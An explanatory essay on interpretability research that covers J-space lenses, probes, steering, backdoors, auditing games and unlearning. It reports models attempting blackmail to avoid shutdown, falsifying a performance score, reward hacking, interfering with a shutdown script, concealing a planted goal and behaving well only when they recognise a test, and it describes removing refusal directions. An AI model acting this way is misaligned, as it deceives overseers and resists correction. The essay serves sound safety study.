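The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, comes out as two words. Nor does the lens show how words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" are easy to connect, but a list containing "user", "lie" and "protect" could mean that the user is lying to protect someone or that the model is about to lie to the user. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, who haven't measured how often this happens.

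A refinement from October 2026 reduces some of the noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions in the text distort the average. Their J++ lens sorts a layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. It also calculates the Jacobians differently and filters out spurious words. The result is still one table per layer, so using it takes no more computation than before. In their tests, it found the unspoken steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They describe this result as preliminary. A cleaner average also doesn't help with routine behaviour that bypasses the J-space.

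### A by-product of training?

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Bergmann (2026) notes in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* that many people thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explicitly leaves that question open.

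A sceptic could object that the J-space is just a by-product of training. A language model is trained to predict text, so one would expect its activations to line up with words it might write. On this view, a method that searches for such patterns is bound to find some, and comparing the J-space to a mental workspace adds nothing.

The first part of this is probably right. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space may consist of words because producing words is all a language model can do. They also found it in a model that had been trained only on ordinary text, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant. But everything a network learns comes from training, and the origin of the patterns doesn't show whether the model uses them. The swaps are evidence that it does. The objection is stronger against the idea that the J-space is *the* place where a model reasons, because a lens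 made from words would miss any reasoning in another form.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who contributed to the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which makes them less likely to be peculiar to Claude. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and don't know whether smaller ones have an equally rich J-space.

### What the lens found in audits

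Reading the J-space takes one multiplication per layer, so a company can apply the lens to far more text than anyone could study with attribution graphs. Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on tests of whether models behave as intended.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens gave "leverage", "blackmail" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7 per cent. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising a test, which the clean test result alone would not have shown.

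The experiment does not show how the recognition worked. With these patterns removed, the model also wrote that it was in a test in only 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. Because the model reads back its own text as it reasons, the absence of those statements may partly explain the change in behaviour. The word "blackmail" could indicate a plan, or only that the model recognised that the scenario was set up to prompt blackmail. In the unmodified runs, it never acted on any such plan.

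In another case, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score. The lens showed the word "manipulation" while the model typed the false values. The transcript already showed the edit, but the lens added evidence that it was not an innocent mistake. The lens was more useful on a model that Anthropic had trained to sabotage code. On ordinary requests, where the output looked unremarkable, it showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the response, but nothing similar for an unmodified model. That result is impressive, though a model trained for one kind of misconduct may show clearer traces of it than a model whose fault developed by accident.

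A list of words is an awkward way to explain why a model gave a particular answer, so some researchers train a second model to describe activations in sentences. In May 2026, Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders. These work like sparse autoencoders, except that they encode the activations as a written description. One part writes the description, another reconstructs the activations from it, and training rewards both parts when the reconstruction closely matches the original activations.

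Such a description can express relations that the J-lens can't, for instance that the model suspects the *user* of testing it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods take much more compute to run and may confabulate, describing things that aren't in the activations. If the rebuilt activations closely match the originals, the description contains enough information to rebuild them, but some of its statements may still be false, because the part that does the rebuilding may not use the false ones. As with a model's account of its own answer, a researcher should treat such a description as a hypothesis and test it with an intervention, such as a swap.

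### Most problems, reliably, by 2027

In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is now weeks away. The J-lens is a big step towards that goal in speed, because software can scan whole transcripts for suspicious words and pass the worst cases to people, but its reliability is much less clear.

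The lens also gives "fictional" when Claude is playing a character for a user, so a company that monitored for such words would flag a lot of harmless role-play. If it ignored the words, it might miss a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

A claim that a method finds "most" of a model's problems is hard to check because nobody has a full list of them. Researchers can plant problems and count how many the method finds, but the planted ones may be easier to find than the others. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was "a very significant likelihood" that circuit tracing would miss the computation that matters for safety. They thought that if it found nothing wrong, people should be only slightly more confident in the model.

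Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and a method detects 25 per cent of such problems with no false alarms. If the method finds nothing, the chance of a problem falls only to 7.7 per cent. If it detected 90 per cent of them, the chance would fall to 1.1 per cent. To place the J-lens between these two detection rates, researchers would have to measure how often it detects problems that they had neither planted nor chosen because the lens had found them.

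## Which limits would remain with better tools?

Better tools will remove some of the obstacles to understanding a network. A more accurate transcoder would explain more prompts, and faster software would reduce the hours people spend on each attribution graph. Other obstacles come from the questions researchers ask, the number of possible inputs, or the people who have to understand the answers. Better tools would reduce some of these partly and others not at all.

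### A dead fish in a brain scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places each have a 5 per cent chance of matching the photographs by luck, about 500 will match.

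Méloux and colleagues argue that AI interpretability has the same problem. They gave random weights to BERT, an older Google language model, so that it had learned nothing, and still found activations that correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes findings like these, but it doesn't remove those from a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. When a probe succeeds, researchers are tempted to conclude that the network has learned to represent what the probe predicts.

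The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose is to repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If there are B copies, then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If ten do, p is about 11 per cent, and the method may be finding something that didn't come from training.

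When they tried this on BERT, probes on every layer of the trained model predicted the tone of a review much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random copies. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can presumably learn to pick out "wonderful" and "awful" even if the network was never trained. Trained models do sometimes beat random ones on this test. In another model, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places clearly better from the last layers of the trained model than from random ones.

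Sparse autoencoders do badly in similar comparisons. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that the features autoencoders identified in random networks often scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) used only trained networks, and found that an autoencoder with part of it kept random scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. The paper also tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though these designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

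Comparison with a random baseline can also be too weak a test. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The model therefore needed the chosen neurons, but there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital, such as Paris. Their activations were nearly the same whatever the question, and replacing them with activations from other capital questions barely changed the answer.

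False findings of this kind result more from current practice than from any lasting limit. Researchers can already randomise a network, and doing so takes little computing.

### Two circuits for one answer

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be only one of several that fit the network equally well. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if only one value fits the evidence. Explanations of networks often aren't identifiable, as a very small example can show.

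Suppose a lender flags an application for review when exactly one of two credit agencies reports a default, because the records then conflict. Logicians call this rule XOR, short for "exclusive or". Write A and B for the two reports, with 1 for a default and 0 for none. A network can apply the rule in at least two ways, using neurons that output zero whenever their sum is negative:

- *Counting*: neuron 1 computes A + B, neuron 2 computes A + B − 1, and the score is neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2.
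- *Comparing*: neuron 3 computes A − B, neuron 4 computes B − A, and the score is neuron 3 + neuron 4.

| A | B | Neurons 1 and 2 | Counting score | Neurons 3 and 4 | Comparing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

If a network contains only one of these circuits, an analyst can see which one by looking at the weights. But a network might contain both, with a final neuron that adds the two scores and raises the flag if the total is above 0.5. Conflicting records then give a total of 2, and removing either circuit still leaves 1, which is enough to raise the flag. An analyst looking for the smallest part of the network that can do the job could report either circuit, and every ordinary application would confirm the report. Preferring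 the simpler explanation doesn't help, because both circuits have two neurons.

An analyst can predict what the lender does with ordinary applications equally well from either circuit. But an engineer who wants to turn the flag off needs to know about both, because removing one leaves the other working. Knowing about only one can also lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. If the agencies started to report disputed defaults as 0.5, and both reported a disputed default for the same applicant, the total would be 1 and the network would raise the flag (last row of the table). An analyst who knew only about the comparing circuit would predict that it wouldn't.

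Méloux and colleagues analyze a similar network and show that testing more interventions can remove the ambiguity. When neither agency reports a default, forcing either neuron 1 or neuron 3 to output 1 raises the flag. An explanation that leaves out either circuit fails to predict one of these results. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

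The same ambiguity also occurs in real language models. Goodfire, Cammarata's company, had published an example in which a model answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* after researchers removed 18 neurons. Yavuz asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary, and tested groups of 12 in three smaller models. The questions needed two steps, such as identifying the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and then naming that country's capital. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step alone into the two-step question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "France" instead of "Paris".

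Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one. Often a few neurons were enough to change the model's preference. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. This happened mostly when the model had been unsure of its answer, though Yavuz noticed that pattern only after seeing some of the results. So even if it is true that "these 12 neurons" produce an answer, other neurons might also produce it.

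However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters continue a sequence of tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt. They extracted 75 circuits for this task. Circuits found with rare tokens looked different from those found with common ones, but connections that seemed specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared kept at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Each search had apparently found one of many interchangeable sets of connections.

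Some methods may avoid the ambiguity. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes splitting a small language model's weights into parts twice, from different random starting points. The two splits largely agreed, but the check covered only two short pieces of Python code. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) proposes describing a network by quantities that have only one possible value, with a proof that researchers can recover them from limited data. Even a unique description is useful only if it answers a question someone has.

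### Explanations for chosen prompts

Researchers usually check an explanation on prompts they chose themselves. In Yavuz's experiment, the neurons selected for one question had similar effects when the question was reworded, but much weaker effects on other questions. Someone who tested only rewordings would have thought the finding was more general than it was.

testingthewaters lists kinds of text on which people should test the new explanations of single neurons. They include gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, jailbreaks, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also suggests a simple standard: an explanation should be more informative about what the model will do than just reading the prompt. Researchers could run these tests now. A claim about *every* prompt is another matter,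 because no list of examples can establish it.

### Ten to the power of 470

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible prompts of 100 tokens. To establish anything about all of them, researchers need a method that covers huge numbers of prompts at once. Computer scientists have shown that, for many questions, no such method is likely to be fast on every network.

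Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied circuits in simple layered networks, which also form a large part of every language model. One question they asked is whether a network has a set of at most k neurons that would give the same output for a certain input if all the other neurons were removed. A researcher can easily check a proposed set by running the network without the other neurons, but finding one is NP-complete. This means no method can be fast on every network unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe. Trying every subset is impractical, since even 300 neurons have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe.

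Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard for shallow networks, and that in general even a guaranteed approximation to the smallest set is infeasible to compute. The problem is harder still if the set has to match the network on *all* inputs. Even checking a proposed set may then take too long, because the researcher has to show that the set and the network don't differ on any input. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits that look right on test prompts often fail on others.

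Proofs like these concern the hardest cases, which may be unlike the networks that people train. Engineers routinely solve large practical versions of some NP-complete problems with programs called SAT solvers, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the single-input questions into a form these programs accept. Trained networks might also have structure that makes their circuits easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

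Researchers can also settle for an explanation that may not be the shortest. For a single input, Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method for finding a set of neurons that is enough to produce the model's output, along with one neuron the set can't do without. The method relies on the fact that if neurons are removed one at a time until the output changes, the last one removed was essential to the set that remained just before that step. Such a set may include many neurons that contribute nothing. One widely used circuit-finding program works in a similar way, removing connections that make little difference, which may be why its results are often useful but vary with small changes in the procedure. The hardness proofs therefore rule out a fast method that guarantees the shortest explanation, but they don't rule out finding a useful one quickly.

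Verifying a model's safety presents similar computational difficulties. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) notes that checking even simple properties of a common type of network over all its inputs is NP-complete. Großmann accepts that this too is a worst-case result and that particular systems or properties may be easy to verify.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

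A broader argument uses Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AI systems that can carry out any computation, and concludes that no general procedure can decide whether such systems are aligned.

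Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply to a finite network whose inputs have a maximum length. The network performs a fixed number of operations for each token, so every run ends, and there are only finitely many inputs. Running all 10^470 prompts and looking at the results would take far too long, but it is logically possible. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) distinguishes between limited and unlimited input lengths for transformers, the type of network used in language models. No algorithm can decide for every transformer whether *any* input would make it give a certain output, but an algorithm can if the input length is limited.

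An agent that can write notes, read them back and keep running indefinitely could carry out any program if it had unlimited memory. Suppose a user tells it to run a program and delete a file if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict whether the agent will delete the file could also predict whether any given program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

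Real agents have large but finite memories, so the theorem is an idealisation even for them, though it is still a good reason not to expect a universal safety checker. It rules out only a method that works for every agent, so it gives no reason to think that a particular agent is impossible to verify. People often prove things about particular programs, and Claude has done so for 123 software libraries. Developers can also stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, so that they no longer have to ask what it might *ever* do.

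### Showing that something is absent

Researchers can show that a model contains a deceptive mechanism by finding one, but to show that it contains none, they have to rule one out in every part of the model they don't understand. Neel Nanda has argued that it is extremely hard to prove absence rigorously, because researchers could always have missed something and nobody knows whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model would be enough.

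Even a tiny unexplained part of a model could be enough to change its answer. Yavuz often needed fewer than 12 neurons to do this. In a model that needs 286,000 neurons for each token, someone who could explain 99.99 per cent of them would still have about 29 unexplained.

One suggested way around this is to run only the part of the model that researchers understand and discard the rest, along with any deceptive mechanism in it. That might work if the understood part worked well enough to use, but present explanations leave out far too much. Researchers can also misunderstand the part they keep. A feature labelled "politeness" might carry other information in the exact strength of its activation, and parts that each seem harmless might do something unexpected together.

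*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can give certain models a hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. A customer who doesn't trust a model's developer therefore can't rule out a planted behaviour by inspection alone, however good the tools become. Faults that arise by accident in training may not be so well hidden.

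### Solutions nobody can follow

Even a correct and complete explanation may be too complicated for people to understand. According to Méloux and colleagues, experiments suggest that people can mentally simulate only systems with a handful of interacting parts.

The physicist Mario Krenn, of the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will probably soon find solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine article. He considers it unacceptable because the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he thinks that tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

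A tool could summarise a 10,000-step solution by grouping the steps in tens, writing one line for each group, and repeating this until four levels of summary led to a single line. A physicist could then start at the top and look more closely wherever something seemed doubtful. This works only if each summary keeps what matters about the ten lines below it. Some solutions may have no such summaries, just as Lillicrap and Kording doubt that networks trained on complicated tasks have a short description.

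Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried to teach people what a network has learned. She and her colleagues worked with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes how they looked for patterns in its activations that were associated with particular plans. They kept the patterns that contained something absent from human games and that helped another AI system choose AlphaZero's moves. For each pattern, they collected chess positions in which it was important.

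Four grandmasters first chose moves in a set of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new positions involving the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
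| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop just to provoke a small pawn move, then retreated. The pawn move weakened the king's defence, which later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster given this position had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the calculations. On new positions involving the same idea, this player found two of AlphaZero's four moves, having found none of the four in the first set.

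The experiment was small and had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's calculations. The final positions may also have been easier, and the fourth player's improvement was only one position. The players apparently didn't learn one idea, which was to value space on the board above recovering lost material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early position rejected it in a later one. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

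So people can learn at least some of what a network has learned, even when it goes against their own principles. But the players were among the best in the world, and they learned from examples instead of a stated rule, so it is hard to tell how completely they understood the ideas. Science also has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and a physicist who could pick the right answer but not explain it to colleagues would probably not be satisfied.

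## Does seeing inside a model give control over it?

Developers can control part of what a model does without understanding all of it. To limit a harmful behaviour, they need a signal that appears when it is about to happen. To correct it, they need something inside the model that they can change without damaging the rest of it. Probes are the simplest tool for the first job, and steering is the simplest for the second.

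### An alarm and a lever

A probe, the small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, can serve as an alarm. One way to build it is to record the activations while a model cheats on some tasks and while it does others honestly, average each group, and subtract. Suppose a layer has just two neurons, and their average activations are (3, 1) when the model cheats and (1, 2) when it doesn't. The difference is the direction d = (2, −1), and the probe scores any new pair of activations (h₁, h₂) as

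score = 2h₁ − h₂

The average cheating case scores 5 and the average honest case scores 0, so the developers might set the alarm to go off above 2.5. A response with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, which sets off the alarm.

*Steering* uses the same kind of direction to change the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × d

With α = −0.8, the response's activations become (0.9, 1.8), and its score falls to 0, the average for honest responses. The model may still cheat, because the direction may accompany cheating without causing it. Steering also changes other readings. If a later part of the network uses neuron 1 to detect whether the user is in a hurry, that reading drops from 2.5 to 0.9. Only readings along directions at right angles to d stay the same.

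Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes alarms of this kind for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The company found a direction by subtracting averages over simple artificial code examples, then looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who build computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about an image program that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles a coding exercise, so the direction probably represents something like gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the examples.

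Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts by three leading open-weight models on three benchmarks. It reports that its probes caught cases missed by a language model reading the reasoning text, and that they worked on data quite unlike their training examples. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result. High rates of cheating can also make a probe look more accurate than it is. If 96 per cent of attempts involve cheating, a probe that flagged every attempt would be right 96 per cent of the time, but it would usually be wrong where cheating is rare.

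The great advantage of probes is that they add little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway and a probe only has to multiply and add them. As Goodfire notes, Anthropic's recent investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts, far too many for people to read and expensive to process with a second language model. When a probe goes off during training, developers can pause the run, or find and repair the impossible tasks that encourage cheating. These changes to the model's surroundings give developers control without requiring them to change anything inside it.

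### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known example of steering is from May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed that feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a similar version, Golden Gate Claude, for a day. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

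The demonstration was strong evidence that the feature influenced the model's behaviour, but it also showed poor control, because the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. Weaker steering does less damage. Later in 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered features related to social bias and found a moderate range of strengths that left the model's general abilities mostly intact. But steering a feature that seemed to concern gender bias also affected answers about age.

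Changes to the weights can spread in the same way. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit looked thorough, because the model then gave directions to Rome when someone asked how to reach the tower. But later work showed that if a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". According to Nanda, the edit left the old fact in place and added a signal for Rome strong enough to override Paris, and that signal overrode other information too.

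Some directions give precise control, though not always to the people who should have it. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that they could largely stop open-weight chat models from refusing harmful requests by removing a single direction from the models' activations. Models altered this way are called "abliterated", and in *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with that word in their names. Users have downloaded some of them millions of times.

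Harabor and colleagues tested whether the user of such a model could switch off a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that starts when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. This seemed possible because probes built by Anthropic researchers earlier in 2024 had detected almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Those probes were built from a model's activations on simple questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from six of Anthropic's questions and steered 16 backdoored models along it, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them.

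A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for the method. The two experiments used different models, so they can't be compared exactly, but they are consistent with the possibility that a direction can predict a behaviour well and be useless for preventing it. Harabor and colleagues also found that steering can damage a model's written answers in ways that don't show up in multiple-choice benchmark scores. Developers who checked only those scores could think that a repair had no side effects.

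### Four teams and a planted goal

Researchers must know what they want to detect or change before they can use probes or steering. The pneumonia researchers didn't know which other bad patterns their networks had learned, and developers of language models are often in the same position. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used a test they called an *auditing game* to see whether investigators could discover a fault without knowing what to look for.

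Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude to have a hidden goal of exploiting its judges' biases. They trained it first on invented documents describing 52 such biases, then on examples of exploiting most of them, and finally on conversations that taught it to conceal the goal. Four teams who didn't know the goal had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

| Teams | Model weights | Training data | Found the goal |
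|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams | Yes | Yes | All three |
| One team | No, messages only | No | No |

The successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features and for the documents that activated them. They also asked the model to write the user's half of a conversation. Its training in concealment had mostly covered the assistant's half, so writing the user's half could reveal what it had learned about the judges.

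Interpretability helped, but the game can't show how much. The team that failed lacked both the weights and the training data, and the data alone might have been enough to succeed, since it contained documents that described the biases. Marks and colleagues would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data to separate the two effects. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have mattered. In his essay on interpretability, Amodei appropriately claims only that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

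Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times with different tools. AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released in early 2026, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models about these behaviours doesn't reveal them. Tools that looked inside a model sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with tools that only sent the model many varied prompts and analysed the replies. Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but didn't improve the agent's conclusions, so the investigator must also be able to use the evidence a tool provides.

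*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer tool that produces written descriptions of a model's activations. Agents given these descriptions investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. They outperformed agents with other tools and could succeed even without the model's training data. The 2025 game did not test that condition, and the result suggests that internal evidence can partly replace the documents used there. However, the evidence comes from the method's inventors and concerns a planted fault.

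Developers have another advantage over outsiders because they usually have a copy of the model from before the training that caused the trouble. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They did this for models with backdoors, models in which narrow training had caused broad misbehaviour, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The neurons that had changed helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Retraining had mostly reused the neurons' existing functions, so descriptions of the original neurons remained useful.

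### The simpler classifier wins

If developers do know what they are looking for, sophisticated tools may be worse than crude ones. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of ways to recognise harmful intent in users' messages. They compared ordinary probes, trained directly on the model's activations, with probes limited to a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They had hoped that probes using the autoencoder's cleaner features would not rely on accidental patterns in the training examples, and so would work better on unfamiliar messages, such as new jailbreaks.

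Instead, ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar messages. With enough features, the autoencoder probes did well on messages like those in the training set, but they were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. An autoencoder keeps what helps it rebuild activations in general, so it can discard a faint signal that matters for one task. A probe with the full activations can still use that signal.

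The result counts against using autoencoders to detect a known danger, but not against using them to search for unknown ones. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, so nobody could have trained one to find the asthma pattern without suspecting it first. An investigator can browse an autoencoder's list of features without knowing what to look for.

The team nevertheless gave autoencoders a lower priority, and the result contributed to the turn towards particular safety problems that Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that December. They now judge a method by measurable results on a task. This can lead them far from interpretability, as in a case Nanda described to Wiblin. A model had interfered with a script that was going to shut it down, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. A colleague read its reasoning text, which suggested that the model was treating its maths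 problems as a task to complete before shutdown. The team added an instruction that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and the resistance fell to zero without anyone needing to look at the activations.

Using single neurons falls somewhere between browsing and probing. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent, or a simple search program, pick neurons whose descriptions matched a kind of harmful text, then used those neurons as detectors without further training. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they were about as good as trained methods. A developer who has just learned of a new danger could therefore start with neurons, though one with thousands of labelled examples should probably train a probe.

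### Knowledge that was still there

Shone and Dunlap also examined *unlearning*, a method of control that many people had hoped would be permanent. It is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers usually check it with an exam on the dangerous subject. If a model that used to do well now does no better than guessing, the knowledge seems to be gone.

The test was WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the experiments, some of the unlearned models chose the right letter only about 25 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four answers. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer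 first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

This second exam needed access to the model's probabilities, but no knowledge of its insides. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had found similar evidence in 2024, also without looking inside the models. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other facts that couldn't be deduced from these. The models recovered 88 per cent of their accuracy from before unlearning. The study of neurons added an explanation of how the knowledge had been hidden, which differed between unlearning methods.

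Some methods worked like a backdoor, with text about cybersecurity triggering a disturbance that spoiled the model's calculations. The methods that looked most successful in the ordinary exam were of this kind. Other methods let the model work out the answer in its middle layers, then suppressed it shortly before the output by strengthening neurons that are active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

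The experiments support this account because reversing the change brought answers back. Each model had about 460,000 neurons. In several models, Shone and Dunlap returned a few dozen of them to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, they removed the one direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations. The right answer then ranked first on 72 to 84 per cent of questions, up from 32 to 47 per cent.

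Nanda told Wiblin in 2025 that the field of unlearning should rename itself "knowledge suppression". Whether suppression is enough depends on who holds the weights. A company that lets people use a model only through its website can block dangerous answers this way and add other safeguards. If it publishes the weights, anyone with some skill can undo the block. Understanding how the block works can stop the company from publishing a model in the mistaken belief that the knowledge is gone, though it doesn't tell the company how to delete that knowledge.

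### Internal evidence before a release

A related problem for a company deciding whether to release a model is that a good score on a safety test may depend on the model recognising the test. Nanda opened his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's attempt to deal with this. In tests for misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Before releasing it, Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns of activations that distinguished artificial situations from realistic ones, suppressed those patterns, and ran the tests again.

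Misbehaviour increased in some tests, as it later did in the blackmail test with the J-lens. Anthropic concluded in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that the model still generally behaved better than its predecessors, and released it. Steering is a blunt tool, but it was useful here because the researchers only needed to measure a difference, not build a product from the steered model. They did have to rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the activations would make the model behave worse. The natural way to check this is to compare against random patterns, as Harabor and colleagues did.

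Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in the audit before release, their method revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. They checked these findings with other methods, such as changing the prompts. A company can use this kind of evidence to judge how far to discount a clean test result. The evidence doesn't settle how much unspoken recognition is too much, and the company that decides this also wants to sell the model.

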